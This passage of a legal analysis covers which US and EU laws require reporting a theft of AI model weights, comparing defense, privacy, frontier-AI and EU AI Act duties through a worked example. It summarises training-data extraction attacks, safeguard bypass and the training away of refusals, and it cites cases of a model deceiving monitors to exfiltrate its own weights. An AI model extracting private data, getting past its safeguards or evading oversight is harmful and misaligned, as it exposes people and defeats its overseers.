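The first duty depends on whether the information is classified. A cleared contractor must report any loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information to the agency that oversees its security. When the contractor learns of a possible violation, it must immediately begin a preliminary inquiry, which includes checking whether the information is classified. If the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the contractor must promptly send an initial report, then a final report when the investigation ends. The rule sets no deadline in hours, though the overseeing agency may. Because the duty covers any loss, it also applies when a storage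 drive disappears without a network break-in, a case the two defense clauses don't cover.

Cleared *defense* contractors have a separate duty that depends on the system affected. They must "immediately" report any cyber incident on a classified system that DoD's designated security office has approved. The report goes to that office and describes the attacker's method and any defense programme information that the incident may have compromised. It must include a sample of the malicious software if the contractor has isolated one. This part of the rule implements 10 U.S.C. 391 and 393, two statutes on contractors' cyber incidents.

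Unclassified commercial weights on a classified network fall under the system duty, so the contractor must report at once if an intruder copies them. Storing the weights there does not make them classified, and their loss does not by itself trigger the content duty. But an intruder who can remove a terabyte from a classified network could probably have removed other files, and the contractor would have to investigate that possibility. DoD may examine the contractor's equipment only to find out whether the intruder took information created by or for DoD, and what it was. An investigation could therefore end without anyone having looked into what happened to the developer's model.

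The case for protecting a model's weights is stronger when the model was trained on classified documents than when it was trained on CUI. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, treats material as derivatively classified when someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information or generates it "in new form". The phrase "in new form" describes training fairly well, and the CUI regulation's definition of re-use doesn't include it. A contractor that loses a model trained on classified documents should assume it has lost classified information unless the responsible agency has decided otherwise.

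A cleared contractor must also promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations, with a copy to its overseeing agency. Under the rule, this duty can extend to activity on unclassified systems. A cleared host might therefore have to tell the FBI about a theft of ordinary commercial weights from an unclassified server if the evidence pointed to a foreign intelligence service.

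### Version B: weights trained on defense documents

In version B, the host owes DoD the same one-hour report as in version A. The training documents matter more for the 72-hour report, which in version A depended on what else the system held. In version B, the weights themselves are probably covered defense information, so the host must report by 09:00 on Thursday regardless of what the prompts contained. The host also can't argue, as it could in version A, that the intruder reached only a separate storage account, because an account that holds these weights is itself a covered system.

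If the proposed CUI rule were in force unchanged, the host would have the same Thursday deadline for the defense contract, unless the FedRAMP exception applied. The host would have to report to CISA under the civilian agency's contract only if the system the intruder entered also held that agency's CUI.

If the host is a cleared contractor, it should also consider filing the FBI report on Monday. It does not yet know who used the stolen credential, but the rule covers *possible* espionage, and a foreign intelligence service is an obvious suspect in the theft of a model trained on defense documents.

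None of these rules requires the host to notify the developer, unless the developer is the main contractor and the host is its subcontractor. In that case, the proposed CUI rule would require the host to tell the developer that it had reported an incident. The developer might also want a copy of the stolen file to search for matching copies online. Because the file probably contains CUI, the host could share it only if the developer had a lawful government purpose for receiving it.

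## Can weights count as personal data under breach notification laws?

Most data breach notices come from laws that protect people whose information a company has lost. A theft of weights could fall under these laws, because language models learn from text about real people and can sometimes repeat it. In the US, a theft of commercial weights alone will rarely require such a notice, since state laws cover only short lists of sensitive data. The EU's law covers far more data, but regulators there have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. These laws are attractive to developers because, unlike the defense and FedRAMP rules, they usually require a company that holds data for someone else to tell that party about a breach.

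### The lists in US state laws

Every US state has a breach notification law. California's applies to any person or business that operates in the state and owns or licenses computerized data that includes personal information, as LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025) explains. The law defines personal information narrowly. According to HIPAA Journal, it includes a person's name combined with a listed item such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number, medical information or a bank account number with its access code. A username or email address with its password also counts, but names and home addresses alone do not.

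The statute, as published on FindLaw, defines a breach as the unauthorized *acquisition* of data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. An intruder who opened a file without taking anything may not have caused a breach under that definition. Some other states, including Florida and New York, also count unauthorized access.

A 2025 amendment, in force since January 1, 2026, gives companies 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify affected Californians, with extra time if the police ask for it or the company is still working out how far the breach went. A company that notifies more than 500 residents must also tell the state's Attorney General within 15 days of doing so, according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*.

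A theft of weights would trigger this law only if the weights contained one of the listed combinations. They could, because training text collected from the web can include leaked spreadsheets and court filings. But a developer would need some reason to believe that its model had retained a particular person's name and Social Security number, and few developers will have checked.

### The GDPR's broader trigger

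The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. It protects any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which could be a job title or a remark on a forum. Its definition of a breach includes accidental loss and unauthorized access as well as theft, so a missing storage drive can qualify.

Under Article 33, a company must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected as well. A company that ignores these duties faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

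### When the host must tell the developer

The GDPR divides these duties between a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller notifies the authority and the public. The processor must notify the controller without undue delay, with no exception for low-risk breaches. If weights are personal data and the host is the developer's processor, the host must therefore report any theft to the developer, even if the developer then decides not to report it to anyone.

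A developer that rents machines to run its own service fits this description. A developer that licenses its model to the host, as on Amazon Bedrock, may not. The host or its customers might be the controller for that copy, in which case the GDPR would not require anyone to tell the developer.

California similarly requires a business that maintains personal information it does not own to notify the owner or licensee "immediately following discovery" of a breach, according to a summary by the California Board of Psychology (2013). The developer owns the weights, so it has a good claim to this notice if they contain listed information. A host could argue that owning a model is different from owning the personal information in it, but it would gain little from arguing this with its own supplier.

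### How much training text researchers have recovered

Training can fit a language model's weights so closely to a passage that the model will reproduce it, even though the model does not keep a copy of its training text. Researchers call this memorization, and several teams have measured it by trying to extract the text.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked the model behind ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, some of which contained real people's contact details.

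Cooper and colleagues used published weights in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B excerpts of 50 tokens from books (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. The probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For an older Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4%.

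Commercial services can leak nearly whole books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave models the opening of a book and repeatedly prompted them to continue. After the team bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the same novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4% before it refused to continue.

These results show that large models can store long passages, but they are weaker evidence about private individuals. Models memorize repeated text far more readily, and a famous novel appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations, while someone's phone number may appear only once. The 2023 experiment is better evidence because it recovered contact details that the researchers had not been looking for.

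### Why extraction is easier with the weights

The host of a model can limit the number of queries, filter the answers and close suspicious accounts. A thief who runs a stolen copy faces none of these controls and can send as many queries as the hardware allows.

The weights also let a thief measure the model's probabilities directly. Cooper and colleagues read off the probability the model assigned to each token in a passage, so they did not have to wait for the model to produce it. A thief could test guesses the same way. Given a name and the first digits of a phone number, the thief could rank every possible ending by its probability. Some services reveal a few of these probabilities, but someone with the weights can see them all.

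Refusals offer little protection either. GPT-4.1's refusal kept most of the novel from the researchers, but a thief with the weights could train the model to stop refusing. Developers often add new defenses after researchers publish an attack, but a stolen copy would never receive them.

A thief still has trouble telling a memorized fact from an invented one. Nasr's team checked its results against a huge collection of web text, but a thief looking for one person's bank details may have no way to check them except through the bank.

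### Two regulators, two answers

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024 by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that language models do not store personal data. According to the paper, a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another, but does not store the full name. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a particular person or that person's property. In the commissioner's view, neither the fragments nor the learned relationships between them do so. The commissioner therefore considers storing a language model on a server irrelevant to data protection law, although the model's inputs and outputs can still contain personal data.

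Hamburg knew about the extraction experiments but discounted them for two reasons. A model may produce text that matches its training data by coincidence, and under the court's case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Hamburg points out that the $200 spent in the 2023 experiment covered only queries, not the researchers' time and expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding "controversial".

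Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that weights look nothing like the original text, but says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in them and that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both "insignificant". Authorities have to judge this case by case. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

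The EDPB also tells authorities to consider situations close to theft, in which unintended third parties might get access to a model or the model itself might be disclosed unintentionally. It notes that measures that make a model's answers safer may not protect against someone with direct access. A developer therefore cannot rely on its output filters to show that the weights are anonymous. Passing tests against standard attacks is not enough either, because the EDPB accepts the results only as evidence of resistance to those attacks.

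The Board has the better argument about storage. A model that reliably reassembles a name from fragments still contains that name. Hamburg is right that no key can restore all of a model's training data, but that makes no difference to a person whose phone number can be extracted from the model.

Hamburg's point about illegal means is harder to dismiss. Extracting data from stolen weights is probably illegal, so a developer could argue that the court's test excludes the thief, and that a theft could therefore never turn an anonymous model into personal data. The Board's instruction to consider unintended disclosure counts against this argument, and it would be strange for a breach law to exclude criminals when they cause so many breaches.

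The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two. Its paper *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone in a given situation is reasonably likely to use the right prompt. For a stolen model, that would depend on who the thief is and what they want. A rival company that wants a cheap model is unlikely to prompt it for people's phone numbers, but an intelligence service might.

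An EDPB opinion does not bind companies directly, but if a national authority declines to follow one, other authorities can take the dispute back to the Board for a binding decision. A developer that relied on Hamburg's paper would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

Courts have considered in copyright cases whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither decided what counts as personal data. The Munich court's reasoning would support the argument that weights contain the text a model can reproduce.

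### California's AB 1008

An early draft of California's AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy act, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats that personal information can take, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. A memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024), shows that by July the wording had become "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* quotes the same phrase from the enacted law.

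The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to data compression and warned that, without the bill, a business might use one to compress personal information and escape the privacy act (Mondaq, *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models*). In a letter published by CCIA (2024), an industry coalition asked the governor to veto the bill, calling the treatment of AI systems as a format for personal information "inaccurate and misleading".

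A company could argue that stolen weights without the software to run them are only part of an "AI system", though much of that software is free. The bigger obstacle is that AB 1008 amended a different statute, section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, as BillTrack50 shows. The breach notification law, section 1798.82, has its own definition of personal information. Even the privacy act's right to sue over a data breach depends on a separate, narrower list of personal information.

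A court might still conclude from AB 1008 that "computerized data" can include data inside a model. The data would then have to be of a type the breach law lists. If it were, the developer could not avoid notification by calling weights a kind of encryption. California's law exempts encrypted data only if it was encrypted with a recognized security method, and training is not one. Hamburg's own paper rejects the comparison with encryption, for reasons that would count against the developer in California.

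### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is rewriting its breach rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information that someone could use to identify a person would not automatically have counted as personal data for every company. A host could then have argued that model weights were not personal data for it, because it had no realistic way to extract anyone's details from them.

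The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that change in the negotiating position it agreed on October 21, 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). It instead proposes that a third party could treat pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers, as non-personal if it could not identify the people behind the data. Companies that process data on another's behalf would stay under the GDPR regardless, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). A host acting as a processor therefore could not use the rule to avoid telling the developer about a theft.

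The Council wants to relax the duty to notify authorities. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 and would report only breaches likely to cause a *high* risk to people. For a theft of weights, the higher threshold matters much more than the extra day. A developer now has to show that harm is unlikely to avoid reporting. Under the Council's proposal, it would have to report only if serious harm was likely, which would be hard to establish for a model trained mainly on public web pages.

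None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only then, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. A June draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the Commission's proposals to ease the GDPR, according to Tar (2026) in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Companies' obligations have not changed for now, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

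### How to notify people nobody can list

If weights are personal data, a developer that loses them will have trouble identifying the people affected. The training text may mention hundreds of millions of people, and nobody knows which of them the model could describe accurately. When a customer database is stolen, the company can usually identify the people affected from the list of customers it contains.

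Under both the GDPR and California law, a company must give notice even if it has no list of the people affected. The GDPR requires the approximate number of people only "where possible", so the notice to the authority can contain an estimate or explain why there is none. If contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead make a public announcement or use an equally effective measure. California allows "substitute notice" when ordinary notice would cost more than $250,000, when more than 500,000 people are affected or when the company lacks their contact details. The company then emails those whose addresses it has, posts a prominent notice on its website for at least 30 days and informs major statewide media.

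A public announcement of this kind would do little for the people who read it. Unlike people whose card numbers have leaked, they would have nothing to cancel, and they could not easily find out what information about them, if anything, the stolen model contains.

A developer that has kept its training data can search it for names that appear near Social Security numbers or medical details, then test whether the model reproduces those details. It can try to notify anyone whose details come out. The search would work better before a theft, since California's 30-day notification deadline may be too short to examine trillions of words. The results would also help the developer decide whether the breach poses a high risk under the GDPR. The risk could be much greater if the model was trained on users' private conversations, for example, than if it was trained on text already on the public web.

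### Version A under the breach laws

In version A of the example case, neither the host nor the developer would normally have to notify anyone under California's law. That would change if the developer knew, perhaps from its own testing, that the model could reproduce Californians' names with their Social Security numbers. The host would then have to tell the developer immediately, and the developer would have 30 days to notify those people.

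The GDPR may not apply. It can cover an American developer that has an office in the EU or offers its model to people there, but the stolen copy was in a region that the host runs for US government customers. The developer could argue that this copy had no connection with its European business. A data protection authority might answer that the same weights serve European users and contain Europeans' data.

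If the GDPR applies and the host is the developer's processor, the host must tell the developer about the breach without undue delay. If it does so at 10:00 on Tuesday, the developer has until 10:00 on Friday to notify the authority, because the EDPB's guidance treats a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has told it. If the developer decides that harm is unlikely because its tests recovered almost nothing about private individuals, it need not notify the authority, but it must record the breach and its reasons in case the authority asks.

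The DoD office and the civilian agency would receive no notice under either law unless the developer announced the theft publicly. The personal data in commercial weights came from the developer's training text, and the agencies are not responsible for it.

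## Which frontier AI laws name model weights, and when do they require a report?

Some newer laws address the dangers of the model itself, whereas breach notification laws protect the people whose data it may have memorized. Some of these newer laws mention weights by name. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and all three require a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The EU's AI Act also ties its reporting duty to harm, but a voluntary code that most leading developers have signed appears to require a report within five days of a serious theft, even if it hurts nobody.

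### Which models and developers the state laws cover

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. The company that trained it is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

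Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", the laws' term for a reportable event, but only large developers face a penalty for not reporting. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue could therefore break the rule without being penalized. Developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, though California and Illinois encourage them to.

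New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's law has no such limit and may apply to developers outside California.

### California requires an injury

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or "exfiltration" (copying them out), but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

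If a thief copies a model and no one is known to have been injured, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an injury and its link to the theft.

The injury does not have to be serious, so a broken finger would satisfy the wording. Fraud in which nobody was injured would not, even if it totaled $900 million.

SB 53 is less clear about how closely the theft and the injury must be connected. If a poisoner used a stolen model to get instructions that the official service would also have given, the developer could argue that the poisoning would have happened anyway and so did not result from the theft. The law excludes publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk, but its clause on weights has no matching exclusion.

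SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has led to death or injury. Read literally, the law therefore doesn't require a developer to warn the police that a terrorist group has stolen a dangerous model until one attack with it has killed or injured somebody and there is an imminent risk of another. A court might read the deadline more broadly in light of its purpose, and a developer that expected an attack would be reckless to rely on the literal reading.

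### Could another part of SB 53 cover the theft?

SB 53 lists three other kinds of critical safety incident, and only one can occur without harm. In that one, a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not cover access by a person with a stolen password. If a model tricked the developer's monitoring system and sent its own weights to an outside server, the developer would probably have to report it within the usual 15 days, even if nobody was hurt.

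SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

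The theft of a very expensive model would almost certainly not itself count as a loss of that size, even though "property" includes intangible property. The developer still has its own copy, and a fall in the company's share value does not count. The loss must also result from something a model did, not from someone stealing the model.

That last point would not apply if an AI agent carried out the theft. An autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a frontier model running such a system could steal weights without human oversight. The loss would still have to exceed $1 billion, and the duty to report would most naturally fall on the attacking model's developer.

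The remaining category is "loss of control" of a frontier model, which also requires death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control." A developer has plainly lost control of a stolen copy, but an ordinary theft with no known death or injury still falls outside all four categories.

Other parts of SB 53 may still affect what a developer does after a theft. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. If the developer promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so. Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. After a theft, a developer could not safely tell the public that its weights were secure, but under this rule it could stay silent.

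The act's whistleblower rules define incidents more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which of a developer's employees the rules protect (those who assess or manage the risk of such incidents), but it does not widen the developer's duty to report. The rules would not protect an engineer at a host who discovered the theft unless the host was also a frontier developer.

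### New York dropped a broader rule

New York's legislature originally passed a reporting rule that did not require an injury. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A large developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

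Even that version did not require a report for every theft. A developer could have argued that a weak model would not help anyone cause harm on that scale, but this would have been hard to argue if an unknown intruder had stolen a leading model, since the intruder could remove its safeguards.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

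The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", as in California. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment, so its broader rule may have been in force for a few days in March 2026.

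The act keeps the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act does not specify which applies if the two fall on different days, so counting from the earlier is safer. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

That office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require reports of all weight thefts. Developers would probably object that an agency cannot bring back the kind of rule the legislature had just repealed. The act's examples are more modest and include further information after a critical safety incident.

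### Illinois required an injury from at least May 2026

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text on May 11, already contained the injury requirement. Lawmakers later moved the first independent audits from 2027 to 2028, among other changes, but kept the clause on weights word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

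The Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident has occurred. The engrossed bill, an earlier version, set the same maximum penalties as New York's amended act.

### The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code

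The EU's duty applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires these companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

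The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of a model is not on the list. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, describes a serious incident as one caused by the development or use of a model, and theft is neither development nor use. A developer could reasonably conclude that the Act alone requires no report until someone uses the stolen copy to do harm.

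According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, so it does not resolve this.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act, goes further than the Act itself. Its safety and security commitments, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), appear to include a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of weights, with a report due within five days of the developer becoming aware. The deadlines for other incidents depend on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for violations of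 fundamental rights.

A developer could still dispute whether a particular theft was serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The Code also exempts a model from its commitment to protect weights if a more capable model is already free to download. That exemption does not cover incident reports, but a developer could cite it to argue that the theft of an outdated model was minor.

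Another objection is that a voluntary code cannot add theft to the incidents the Act defines. That may be legally correct, but a developer that had promised to follow the Code's deadlines would find it awkward to argue.

#### What signing the Code means

The Code is not binding law, even for developers that sign it. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods instead. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists less administrative work and more legal certainty as the benefits of signing. A signatory that concealed a theft would weaken its claim to those benefits and might have to prove its compliance another way.

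The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but breaching the Code carries no separate fine. The Commission has published a form for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

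By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large clouds, but they signed as providers of their own models, so they did not commit to reporting the theft of another company's weights from their servers.

### The rules compared

| Law or code | Who reports | Is harm required? | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
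|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Yes, death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developer | Yes, death or bodily injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developer | Yes, death or bodily injury | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |
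| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Yes, one of the listed harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory that provides such a model | Apparently not, for a serious theft of weights | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Apparently five days | None of its own |

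The state penalties apply only to large developers. All three state acts also set a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The developer's duty depends on the host

None of these rules requires a host to report the theft of another company's model. The state acts require a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", so even a host that trains its own frontier models need not report incidents involving models it only stores.

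The host will usually discover the theft, but the developer's reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. If the host stays silent, the developer may never connect a later injury with the stolen weights, and its deadline may never start. The state acts do not require the host to tell the developer, so the developer has to rely on its contract with the host.

A host could choose to tell the state directly, because all three states must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

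If New York sued a large developer over an incident, the developer could argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, such as a host that had hidden the theft. But the developer could not sue the host under the act, because only the attorney general can sue over violations.

### Should the duty wait for an injury?

The findings at the start of SB 53 offer some support for requiring a report only when a theft injures someone, though they don't explain the requirement. Lawmakers wanted "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against material risks, and they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Requiring an injury reduces the number of reports by limiting them to thefts that have done real damage. An injury is also easier to establish than the "increased risk" in New York's 2025 bill, which a developer would have had to judge within days of a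 theft.

California's enacted law also omits a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, which an Assembly committee had added to the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

A supporter of the requirement could also argue that a small harm gives the government enough warning to prevent a large one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained incident reporting in roughly these terms. It gave harms from unauthorized access to weights as an example of what governments need to know about to step in before a catastrophe.

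The same findings can also be used to argue against the injury requirement, because they state that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A dangerous model becomes an emerging risk on the day someone steals it. If the state learns of the theft only after an injury, investigators may have lost their best chance of finding the copy before it spreads. New York's legislature accepted a risk-based reporting duty in 2025 but gave it up in negotiations with the governor.

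Requiring a report only after an injury makes less sense for stolen weights than for a model the developer still runs. When someone misuses the developer's own service, the developer has records that may reveal the harm. It has no records from a stolen copy, so it is unlikely to learn of the injury that triggers its duty to report.

California's planned reviews may not revisit this choice. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but its instructions do not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

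### Could federal law override the state acts?

Congress could replace the state acts with a federal law but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal challenges to state AI laws, according to the online encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Such an order cannot repeal a state law, so the acts stand unless Congress or a court intervenes. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

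For stolen weights, all three state acts use the same trigger, and a developer that reports within 72 hours will meet every state's ordinary deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the acts as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. That is closer to the rules for stolen weights than the description in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which presents New York's law as creating another separate state standard. Companies that want a single federal rule can still point to the different deadlines.

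Each act also lets a developer follow a future federal reporting rule instead of the state's, once the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. The states would be unlikely to designate CISA's rule under CIRCIA, the critical infrastructure law, even after CISA finishes it, because Congress did not design CIRCIA to deal with catastrophic risks from AI.

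SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Defense Department contract barred the developer from disclosing an incident, the contract would override California's reporting duty. The exception would not help a developer whose host holds the government contract instead, as can happen when the developer only licenses its model. New York's act has no such exception.

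### The example case after January 1, 2027

We assume that the stolen model is a frontier model, its developer is large, and the theft happens after the New York and Illinois acts take effect.

In version A, nobody has to report the theft to any of the three states, even after the host tells the developer at 10:00 on Tuesday, because the host did not train the model and the developer knows of no injury. If the developer has signed the EU Code and offers the model in Europe, it should plan to report to the AI Office by Sunday, five days after it became aware of the theft. It should plan to do so even though the stolen copy was reserved for US government customers, because the weights are identical to the ones that serve its European users.

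Suppose that, three months later, someone uses the stolen copy to plan an attack that injures one person. The police trace the attack to the copy and tell the developer at 10:00 on a Monday. The New York and Illinois reports are due by 10:00 that Thursday, and California's report is due 15 days after the call. If another attack seems imminent, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, although the police would probably know already.

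If the host had never mentioned the theft, the developer might assume the attacker had used the official service. The developer would then have no reason to think the clause on stolen weights applied, and might report nothing.

The result is the same in Version B, because none of these rules depends on what the training documents contained. The developer has a weak argument that a model fine-tuned for the DoD office is no longer one of "its" frontier models. The argument is stronger if the host did the fine-tuning, but still weak, because the developer did nearly all the training that produced the stolen weights.

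In both versions, none of these rules gives the DoD office or the civilian agency a right to be notified. The three states may pass a developer's report on to the federal government but do not have to, and without an injury the developer would not have to file one.

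## Do securities, trade secret or export control laws require a report?

The state AI laws require a report only after stolen weights injure someone. Securities law, which protects a company's investors, can require a public announcement within days of a theft. A developer with shares listed in the US would probably have to announce the theft of its best model, while a large host that only stored the weights might not. Trade secret law protects weights but doesn't require anyone to report their loss. Export control law requires a report only in unusual cases, and the US repealed its only control specific to weights in November 2026.

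### Item 1.05 and the four-day deadline

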